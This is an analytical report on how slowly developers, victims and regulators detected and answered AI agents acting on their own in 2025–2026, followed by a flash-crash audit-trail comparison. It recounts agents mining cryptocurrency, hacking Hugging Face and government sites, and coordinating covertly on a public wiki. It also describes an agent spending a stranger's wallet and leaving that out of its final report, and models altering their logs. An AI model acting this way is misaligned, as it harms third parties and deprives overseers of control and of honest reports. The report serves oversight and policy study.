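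The researchers' own monitoring missed the activity. ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) reports that the first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which filters traffic entering and leaving its servers. The firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic typical of mining. The researchers checked their training logs and found that the alerts coincided with the agent, ROME, running code. Without the logs, they would have known something was wrong with a server but not that an AI agent was responsible. They then tightened the restrictions on ROME and began filtering unsafe behaviour out of its training data.

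The paper appeared on 31 December 2025, and the press took another 67 days to notice the mining. ZDNet Korea's *알리바바 AI에이전트, 스스로 가상자산 채굴 시도* credits The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, with reporting it on 8 March 2026. If the passage was in the first version of the paper, anyone could have read it before then, but few people look for security incidents in a long technical paper on training agents.

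The press accounts leave out when the mining happened, how much ROME mined and who would have received the coins. The delay before the firewall alert could have been minutes or weeks.

### A stranger's wallet

On 26 June 2026, during internal training, OpenAI asked a research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Developers use Sepolia to try out programs without risking real money, but they still pay a small fee in test tokens. OpenAI did not give the model a wallet with tokens in it or permission to spend anyone else's.

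Grigera Naón reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026) that the model first tried to get free test tokens and failed. It then checked 362 wallet addresses, found one with enough tokens and paid the fees from it. In its logged reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because access to the wallet was already public and the tokens had no cash value. In its final report, it described the task as complete and left out the unauthorised spending.

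Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that the tokens have no value outside testing, so the wallet's owner lost almost nothing. But an agent that was short of funds had found and spent someone else's, and OpenAI did not discover the payment until 25 September, 91 days later, during an audit of earlier runs. It published its findings on 15 October, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

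Engadget describes the model as hiding what it had done. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* offers a milder explanation, that the model had already justified the spending and so did not treat it as something to explain. The motive makes little difference to detection, since a supervisor who read only the final report would not have learned about the spending in either case.

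The payment had been on Sepolia's public ledger since the day it happened, but nothing there marked it as unauthorised, and the wallet's owner had little reason to check a balance of test tokens with no monetary value.

### The delays side by side

The other incidents involved access to computers rather than money. From late May, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, to exchange messages about their tasks (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. The portal does not contain individual medical records, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

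In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. That date comes from a technical report OpenAI published in August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also broken into three outside organisations, during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

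The brackets give the time since the activity began, and a question mark means that the date is an inference.

| Case | Activity began | Developer knew | Affected party knew | Public knew | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's mining | Before 31 December 2025? | After the firewall alert, date unpublished | Same as developer | 31 December 2025 (paper), 8 March 2026 (press) | Alibaba Cloud's firewall |
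| Test wallet | 26 June | 25 September (91 days) | Not reported | 15 October (111 days) | OpenAI, in an audit |
| German wiki | 24 May | 22 June? (29 days) | 2 June (9 days) | 4 September (103 days) | A wiki moderator |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September (at most 84 days) | 10 September (84 days) | 23 September (97 days) | OpenAI? |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | By 16 July (at most 5 days) | Breach: 16 July (5 days); OpenAI's role: 21 July (10 days) | Hugging Face |
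| Anthropic's tests | April | By 30 July (at most 4 months) | Not reported | 30 July (3 to 4 months) | Not reported |

OpenAI has not said when it learned about the wiki. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers who uncovered the episode took this as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. Anonymous sources told Reuters only that officials had known for weeks by early September, according to a passage Willison quotes. The table uses 22 June, the day the activity stopped, but OpenAI's leaders may have learned much later.

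The Medicare figure could be misleading in the opposite way. OpenAI told the Australian agency on 10 September, but it may have found the intrusion long before. In that case, OpenAI would have spent much of the 84 days deciding what to do or whom to tell, and better monitoring would not have shortened that time.

Noticing after about three months isn't necessarily too late. In the earlier model, activity that doubled every month would still be small by then. But agents copying themselves between household devices, as in the earlier example, could number in the thousands in half that time.

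### Victims who were paying attention

Hugging Face noticed quickly because it was the victim and had people looking for intruders. The intruder took several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, according to the company's account in Scientific American. Hugging Face had replaced some of the stolen credentials before anyone connected the attack to OpenAI.

Tracing the breach to OpenAI's agents took longer and required evidence from both companies. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about a separate problem on its own network led OpenAI to investigate its agents. It found credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had also found an outside account used by the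 agents.

The wiki's moderator noticed after nine days. DseWiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), so a sudden run of new pages stood out. The same pages might have gone unnoticed on a busy site. The moderator treated them as spam and began deleting them, although about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. (Anyone can choose such a name, so this was a clue rather than proof.)

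The agents kept editing after the moderator noticed their pages. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, two weeks after the moderator first intervened, and some made backup copies of pages they expected to be deleted. The moderator could delete pages but had no control over the computers the agents ran on. The main activity ended 20 days after the moderator noticed it, probably because OpenAI stepped in.

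A theft of real money would probably be discovered sooner than the wallet payment was, because the owner would miss the money. But if an agent sold an honest service, its customers would get what they paid for and have nothing to report. So the fastest detection in the table gives little reason to expect anyone to notice lawful earnings quickly.

### Warnings that did not lead to a shutdown

OpenAI was slower than the nine-day delay for Hugging Face suggests. Around 26 May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of internet access that OpenAI did not allow. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test that later led to the break-in. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

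Agents overloaded a shared software service, and on 5 July staff found that the agents had also gained administrator-level control of it. Staff took the service offline, withdrew the agents' access and added new restrictions. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the public internet.

OpenAI accepts that some of these early signs could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. At least on 27 June, though, people with the power to stop the test had seen the activity and judged it tolerable, so detection was no longer the problem. Their decision may have been understandable, because a cybersecurity test is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like an attack.

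An alert is easier to judge when the activity is clearly out of place. Traffic typical of mining had no legitimate use on ROME's training servers, so the firewall's warning was hard to dismiss. Alerts about a trading agent's payments would be harder to judge, as in the cybersecurity test, because unusual transactions would be part of the agent's job.

### Outsiders reading public records

Four researchers who worked for neither OpenAI nor the wiki found the wiki posts. After the Hugging Face attack, they searched the public internet for traces of AI agents, using an AI model to suggest where to look. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it.

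Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies the oversight of AI, found more activity in the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security problems. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. They have good evidence of agent activity from 6 March and weaker evidence from November 2025.

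The records include failed attempts to break into three providers of public data. The agents had been looking up ordinary information, such as pharmaceutical statistics, and turned to hacking when simpler requests failed. These attempts were three to four months old when Transluce published its report on 23 September.

| Target | Date of attempts | Days until Transluce's report |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | 121 |
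| Data USA, a site for US government data | 28 May | 118 |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | 95 |

Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. The evidence on the New Mexico attempts is weaker, and they do not attribute all of the scans to OpenAI. They also warn that the public records are incomplete, so successful attacks could have happened elsewhere.

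A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, added evidence from a Portuguese web archive. Agents had made crude, unsuccessful attempts to hack a US Department of Education site and Canada's national archives, and had probed the sites of several other American agencies. The researchers found no case in these records of an agent obtaining non-public information.

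The oldest well-supported activity had been on record for 201 days when Transluce reported it, but someone who is already reading public records can notice activity quickly. The same records contained attempts in September to break into a cryptocurrency exchange and trade there, as Nolan reports in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (2026). Transluce placed these attempts in the most recent activity, which continued until at least 16 September. If they happened then, the public heard about them within about a week. The attempts failed, and it isn't certain whose agents were involved, but they are closer to independent economic activity than anything else found in these records.

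This kind of search works only where agents leave public traces. A wiki keeps its old pages and a scanning service publishes its results, but a bank doesn't publish its customers' payments. Cryptocurrency ledgers are public but don't identify agents, whereas the researchers could read what the agents wrote on the wiki.

### The cases nobody has found

The measured delays may be too short, because a table of known incidents leaves out any that are still undetected, including those that take longest to notice. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, found 18 more websites that OpenAI's agents had used between May and July, and thought it "almost certain" that there was more that nobody knew about (Express Tribune, 2026).

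This effect can be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that incidents have begun at a steady rate over the past six months, and that each takes between zero and twelve months to detect, with every delay in that range equally likely. The true average delay is six months. But only a quarter of the incidents would have been detected by now, after an average of two months. Someone who looked only at those cases would think detection was three times faster than it is.

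The measured delays also depend on when people started to look. The public learned about the wiki after 103 days. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack 58 days into that period, and the investigators published 45 days later. If Hugging Face had never noticed the break-in, the investigators might not have searched at all. A conspicuous attack helped expose older, quieter incidents, but a small business that harms nobody may not prompt a similar search.

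Most of the sample also comes from one company, which further weakens it. By mid-October, OpenAI had publicly listed 19 incidents in which its models broke instructions or safety rules. The list may be long because OpenAI's agents misbehave more than others, or because OpenAI looks harder or discloses more, since a company that kept no logs and ran no audits would have no incidents to report.

### Logs and newer monitoring

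Future delays may also be shorter than these, at least inside AI companies. The agents ran on their developers' computers, which recorded the agents' actions and often their written reasoning. OpenAI could therefore work out in September what a model had done in June, and why. According to Grigera Naón, after the wallet case OpenAI added protections against internet access in similar tests. It also extended its monitoring to all model activity, and security staff are alerted immediately if a model goes online without permission.

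If this works as described, staff might learn of a similar payment within minutes. OpenAI also says that the safeguards in its commercial products would have classified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. The company is assessing its own systems, but the claim is plausible because it had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

Logs are useful only if someone can review them. After the Hugging Face attack, METR (2026) received over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from the data. Redwood Research, which took part in the review, notes that almost all of the data came from 7 to 13 July, so the review did not cover the message boards that agents had used since May.

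Agents can also interfere with the evidence. Some models deleted or altered records of what they had done, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). Reading an agent's reasoning may also become less useful. Nolan reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of Astra, its newer model, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. This matters because in the wallet case, the model left the payment out of its final report but discussed it openly in its reasoning.

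There has been little time to test the new controls. OpenAI announced stricter ones on 18 August, and Transluce found similar activity at least four weeks later, but could not establish that all of the activity came from OpenAI. The controls also don't cover downloaded models, whose users keep the logs and may never have a reason to audit an agent that makes money.

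## After detection: what companies, banks and governments did in 2026

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, about a week after the attack had ended. In two and a half days, about 700 agents had carried out some 17,600 actions, according to figures from California's later lawsuit, reported by Infobae. After the detection, companies and governments could only try to prevent another attack or limit its size.

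Their main responses came over the next four months. The table counts from 21 July, when the public learned of OpenAI's role.

| Response | Date | Kind | Days after 21 July | What it limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Announced 18 August | Voluntary restraint | 28 | Some training of its newest models, for two weeks |
| OpenAI's disclosure framework | 16 September | Disclosure | 57 | Nothing directly |
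| OpenAI's second pause | Announced by 25 September | Voluntary restraint | 66 | Work with tools by its most capable models |
| Bank blocks | Reported 22 October | Blocking access | 93 | Outside agents using customers' accounts |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | Legal compulsion | 118 | Nothing yet |
| Arizona's criminal investigation | Announced 18 November | Legal compulsion | 120 | Nothing yet |

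Not all of these actions were reactions to the Hugging Face attack. The banks had their own concerns, and OpenAI paused a second time after a new incident.

### Pauses and disclosure at the AI companies

OpenAI seems to have responded faster as the summer went on. Its first pause came up to four weeks after it identified its agents as the attackers. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI announced its second, wider pause within five days. Anthropic also said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

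A company controls the computers and needs nobody's permission, so it can pause quickly and decide by itself when to start again.

OpenAI told lawmakers around the start of September that it was working on an automatic kill switch, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Such a switch could prevent a repeat of 27 June, when staff saw the activity that led to the attack and let the test continue. But somebody has to choose in advance what triggers it, and a trigger designed for break-ins might not respond to an agent that receives small payments.

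OpenAI was slower to decide what it should tell the public. Its officials knew about the German wiki episode before Reuters reported it on 4 September. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the episode because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The day after the Reuters report, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. It published its framework 12 days after the Reuters report.

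The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. An incident can qualify without causing harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Any employee can report a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. An employee who thinks an incident should be made public but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

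OpenAI's deadlines for disclosing a case depend on how much investigation it needs. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve outsiders, will take longer. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been one of these, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The deadlines therefore don't cover the cases outsiders most need to hear about, although OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating.

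OpenAI published six incident reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework describes the behaviour as observed in the previous six months, but the earliest incident dated from October 2025, about 11 months before publication. In one case, a model could not find the earnings data it needed, so it looked for credentials it had not been given and then made up the data. OpenAI warned that the six cases were not a complete list and did not show how often its models misbehave.

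The test-wallet payment was an early trial of the framework. OpenAI disclosed the payment 20 days after finding it, or about 14 business days, which is slightly over the 12-day limit. The limit may not have applied, because the wallet belonged to an outsider. OpenAI disclosed the payment even though it did no real harm, which it had not done with the wiki.

Faster publication would have shortened the total delay in the wallet case only slightly, because most of that delay came before OpenAI found the payment.

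### Banks shut out other people's agents

The banks' action affected agents from every developer. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents from its platforms, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them too. In most of the cases she describes, the agent got in because a customer had given it their username and password, which most banks' rules forbid.

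Mills's sources also described agents that phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. These claims are hard to assess because the sources are anonymous and gave few details. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". There were no confirmed reports of customers losing money, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.

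Accounts differ on how well banks can detect these agents. According to Gulf News, a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block agents that use customers' logins. Mills's sources said many banks could not tell whether a user was directing an agent's activity. One executive struggled to distinguish an agent that a customer had authorised from one that had gained access by itself.

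Both accounts could be true, because recognising software at the login page is easier than finding out who gave it instructions. A bank that blocks every outside agent only has to recognise the software, but it also shuts out agents that are doing what their users asked.

The number of agents caught so far seems small. Rick Wurster, chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, which has millions of customers, said his firm was blocking attempts by the major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. That figure excludes any agents Schwab failed to recognise, so it doesn't show how many got through.

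Banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. According to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*, an agent could move a customer's idle cash to a higher-interest account elsewhere. If many customers used such agents, banks would lose a cheap source of funding. A bank might also have to pay for a transfer that the customer never intended. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan are rewriting their terms to make clear who is liable.

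These motives may explain why the banks acted before anyone had confirmed a loss. They also make the blocks weaker evidence that the banks had found something dangerous.

Most banks allow, or plan to allow, agents to read account information but not to move money. Citi lets customers share limited data through approved providers, and Schwab is building a connection that would let agents check balances and do research. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human involved whenever money leaves an account.

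The blocks would have little effect on many of the agents in earlier sections. They stop an agent from logging in as a human customer, but a company could still give its agent a corporate card, as Andon did with Luna. They also don't affect an agent that keeps its money in a cryptocurrency wallet.

### California and Arizona

California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. On 16 November it sued OpenAI, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first state lawsuit over the attacks. A separate coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

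The lawsuit relies on general laws that long predate AI agents. California alleges that OpenAI competed unfairly by telling the public it tested its models under strict controls while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges a public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with rights that everyone shares, such as the use of a road. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay money.

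California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. The complaint counts 27 publicly reported incidents, according to Infobae. If both figures cover the same kind of event, about two thirds of the incidents were still undisclosed two months after OpenAI published its framework.

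Nobody has published a list of the 80 incidents. "Losing control" could mean anything from an attack on another company to a file uploaded without permission. The attorney general's office also calls them "cyber incidents", which sounds narrower. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiries. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. If California's account is right, even a government with subpoena powers could not quickly find out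 what the agents had done unless the developer cooperated.

Arizona's claims are more alarming, but there is much less evidence for them. Reuters reported that on 18 November, Attorney General Kris Mayes announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She did not name any banks or the other companies, or publish any evidence. She said her office had been in contact with Arizona banks but would not say how they had responded. The investigation may end without charges.

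Mayes might have meant the agents that log in with their customers' passwords, though many people would not call that an infiltration. Or she might know of a break-in that is not yet public. Infobae reported that outages at several American banks the previous week had increased fears of attacks by agents, but that nobody had disclosed such an attack.

Neither state has yet limited what any agent can do, so their response lag is still growing. In the earlier model, activity that doubled every month would have grown about 15-fold in the 118 days before California sued, from $10,000 to a still small $150,000 or so a month. But if a court took two more years to issue an order, the activity would pass $100 million a month long before the order came. Activity that doubled every four months would reach only about $1.3 million a month by then. Lawsuits may therefore be quick enough to contain slow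 growth, but a company or bank would have to contain fast growth before a court acted.

### When the law requires a report

New laws on AI incidents could let governments learn of a case before a newspaper or a victim reports it. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents, without anyone's permission, has been running a small online service and has kept $5,000 in a wallet. The customers got what they paid for and nobody was harmed. The table shows whether the developer would have to report it.

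| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does the public see it? | Is a report due on the $5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not routinely | No |
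| EU code of practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of incident | As above | Not routinely | No, unless a serious breach was involved |
| California's SB 53 | Certain deaths or injuries, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only in anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 | Probably not |
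| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Through the office's annual reports | Probably not |
| OpenAI's framework | An unauthorised action, even a harmless one | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public | Yes | Yes, but only by OpenAI's own choice |

The EU law applies this duty to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets more detailed deadlines. If an agent copied its own weights to a rented server, the developer could have to report it within five days, because that would be a serious cybersecurity breach. If the agent earned money without leaving the developer's computers, the developer might have nothing to report. The wiki episode did not clearly fit the code's categories either, according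 to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

In California, the developer might have to file a report if the agent hid its business from them. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could easily argue that hiding $5,000 in a wallet does not show such a risk.

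Even the Hugging Face attack might not have met California's definition, since nobody was injured and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. This may be one reason the state's reported claims are based on older laws.

These laws mostly cover violence, large-scale damage and crime. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly refers to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. An agent that earned its money honestly has done none of these things, even if nobody allowed it to keep the money.

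A law could cover the $5,000 by requiring developers to report whenever an agent gets money or computing power without permission. The main drawback is that officials might receive hundreds of reports and overlook an important one. OpenAI alone may have had more than 80 losses of control, and many unauthorised payments would be as trivial as the one from the test wallet. A minimum sum would reduce the number of reports, but developers would then not have to report the earliest and smallest cases, which are the easiest to stop.

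Another design question is who should judge how serious an incident is. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues that the developer will have the fastest access to the technical evidence but also strong commercial and political reasons to settle quickly on a reassuring story. It recommends keeping the record of what the system did separate from any interpretation, at least at first. This would suit a broad reporting rule, because a developer could report within days that an agent had received $5,000 and leave others to judge how much that mattered.

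The reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident, so a shorter deadline would not help if nobody had noticed the agent. California partly addresses this by also letting the public report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. A suspicious customer or a bank employee could file a report, though they would usually know much less than the developer about what happened.

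### Two readings of the year

People acted within months, which could be a reason for optimism. By late November, two leading developers had paused some of their work, large banks had blocked outside agents, and two states had taken legal action. The federal government has done less. President Trump dismissed warnings that AI threatens human existence, and the agreement the White House organised with AI companies is not binding. But legislators are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters.

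The opposite reading is that AI companies and states mainly reacted to embarrassing break-ins, and an AI system quietly earning money would not look like a break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, disclosed incidents months after they happened.

The wiki episode is good evidence for this pessimistic reading, because it did little obvious damage and OpenAI kept quiet about it. An agent running a small, honest business would resemble that episode more than the attack on Hugging Face. California would also find it harder to sue, because the business wouldn't have disrupted anyone's services. The state might still argue that the developer had misled the public about its control of the agent.

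The banks are the main exception, since they acted without a confirmed loss. But an agent inside a customer's account threatened their deposits and could have made them liable for its mistakes. A bank would have less reason to object to an agent that was itself a profitable, fee-paying customer. OpenAI's disclosure of the wallet payment is also encouraging, although the company made it while several states were investigating and journalists were looking for more cases.

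OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a clear warning will come again. One reason to share her doubt is that developers will probably fix the most conspicuous failures first. Better network controls might prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face but do little about an agent that earns money through services it is allowed to use. There would then be fewer alarming incidents, but the risk from independent economic activity might not fall.

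Many more agents will be working with money, and some will probably fail in obvious ways, but those failures may not make clear how people should respond. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of the 2026 incidents. People who accept this may respond to the next incident by improving their network security, without asking whether anyone is checking what their authorised agents earn and spend.

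## Automated trading: how long regulators took to see it

Share trading is the best-documented earlier case of software becoming economically important faster than regulators could follow. In automated trading, a program decides when to send an order, at what price or to which exchange, following rules written by a person. Firms owned these programs and kept the profits, so the programs were less independent than a self-sustaining agent would be. But people did not approve individual orders, and by 2010 a program could move a large part of the market before anyone could intervene.

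### From the trading floor to the server

In January 2005, the New York Stock Exchange handled about 79% of the trading in its own listed shares, much of it through people on its floor. By October 2009 it handled 25%, and most of the rest had moved to electronic exchanges and private trading systems. Daily trades in those shares rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million over the same period, doubling about every 20 months.

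The fastest programs belonged to high-frequency traders, firms that may buy and sell the same share within a fraction of a second. The research firm TABB Group estimated that they accounted for about 21% of US share volume in 2005 and 61% in 2009. Other estimates differed, partly because nobody had the data to check them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, acknowledged in *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) that researchers still could not precisely identify high-frequency traders.

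Regulators knew that automated trading was growing, and in January 2010 the SEC asked the public for views on its effects. But they couldn't easily see which customer had sent which orders across dozens of trading venues, and they needed that information less than four months later to investigate the flash crash of May 6.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

US shares were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* puts their value at about $4.1 billion. The regulators did not name the seller, but press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas.

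The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the regulators' final report, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes. If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program would increase its sales from 900 to 4,500, even if the extra trades came from firms passing the same contracts back and forth. Something like this happened shortly after 2:45, when high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

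The percentages below compare prices with the previous day's close and come from slides that the SEC (2010) prepared for a meeting later that month.

| Time (p.m.) | Dow Jones index | E-mini futures | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | −1.5% | −1.8% | Bad news from Europe had pushed prices down |
| 2:40 | −3.9% | −4.4% | The sell program had run for eight minutes, and prices began to fall much faster |
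| 2:45–2:47 | −9.2% | −9.2% | Both reached their lows |
| 3:00 | −5.0% | −5.1% | Prices had recovered about half of the loss |
| 4:00 | −3.3% | −3.5% | The market closed |

The fall in the futures ended with an automatic response. At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price rose when trading resumed, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). (The CFTC, or Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulates futures.)

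Many individual shares kept falling. Procter & Gamble reached its low at 2:47:15, down 36% from its price at 2:40. Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at one cent at 2:47:54 (*“Flash Crash” on May 6, 2010*, 2011). Such prices were possible because some trading firms had left placeholder offers to buy at prices where they never expected to trade. When the serious buyers withdrew, automatic sell orders reached these placeholders.

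The plunge wiped out $862 billion in 20 minutes, according to the Bloomberg report in InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010), though most of the value soon returned. Exchanges cancelled only trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40 p.m., so a sale at half the earlier price stood.

### Five months to explain twenty minutes

Regulators found the large seller within five days of the crash, and the CFTC's chairman described its trading to Congress on 11 May. They didn't publish their final account until 30 September, 147 days after the crash, because they first had to work out what other traders had been doing.

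The CFTC worked much faster than the SEC. It had a detailed analysis of E-mini trading by early July, partly because the contract traded on a single exchange. The SEC took nearly five months to rebuild the order books (the lists of offers waiting to trade) for thousands of stocks on many venues, and it estimated that the result covered only 90% of the day's trades and orders.

The SEC processed more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges. But when staff tried to combine the exchanges' older records, they could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence.

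Regulators also had trouble identifying who was trading. The exchanges' records showed which broker had handled an order, but not which customer had placed it. Regulators could request customers' names from brokers through a separate system, but it gave only the date of each trade, not the time. The same customer could also appear under different names at different brokers. Investigators could combine the sources by hand, but this could take months.

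Even then, people disagreed about the cause. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) read the report as showing no single culprit. In *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, Varma (2010) complained that it had impressive graphs but few convincing explanations.

The report also left out a trader whom US prosecutors later accused of contributing to the crash. British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, on 21 April 2015, almost five years after the crash. Prosecutors alleged that he had used a program to push the E-mini price down by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but it is still unclear how much he contributed to the crash.

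The CFTC had the full E-mini order book within two months, and the exchange had questioned Sarao about some of his orders in 2009, so missing data cannot explain most of this delay. Someone still had to look for the right pattern and then build a case that would stand up in court.

### What an audit-trail record contains

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a remedy for the missing data: the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of orders for US shares and share options. Brokers and exchanges report each event in an order's life, such as receiving, passing on, changing, cancelling or completing it. Each record gives the exact time, the price, the size, the firm handling the order and a code for the customer.

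Each firm uses its own order numbers. The database links these numbers in a chain and gives the chain one identifier, so an investigator can follow an order from the customer through several brokers and exchanges. An invented, simplified example shows why the customer code also matters.

| Time | Customer | Broker | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | 7 | A | Offers 10,000 shares for sale at $20.05 on one exchange |
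| 10:00:00.900 | 7 | B | Buys 2,000 shares at $19.98 on another exchange |
| 10:00:01.000 | 7 | A | Cancels the whole sell offer |

The customer code lets an investigator see that the same customer offered a large number of shares, bought at a lower price elsewhere and withdrew the offer a tenth of a second later. Without the code, these orders look like ordinary ones from customers of two different brokers. Doing this once proves little, since people change their minds, but doing it 500 times in a week would look like spoofing.

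The investigator can compare each order with the prices at that moment and work out what rule might have produced it. But they would need the program's code or the trader's instructions, which the firm keeps, to confirm the rule. The fields the SEC listed in 2012 also don't identify the program that chose the order.

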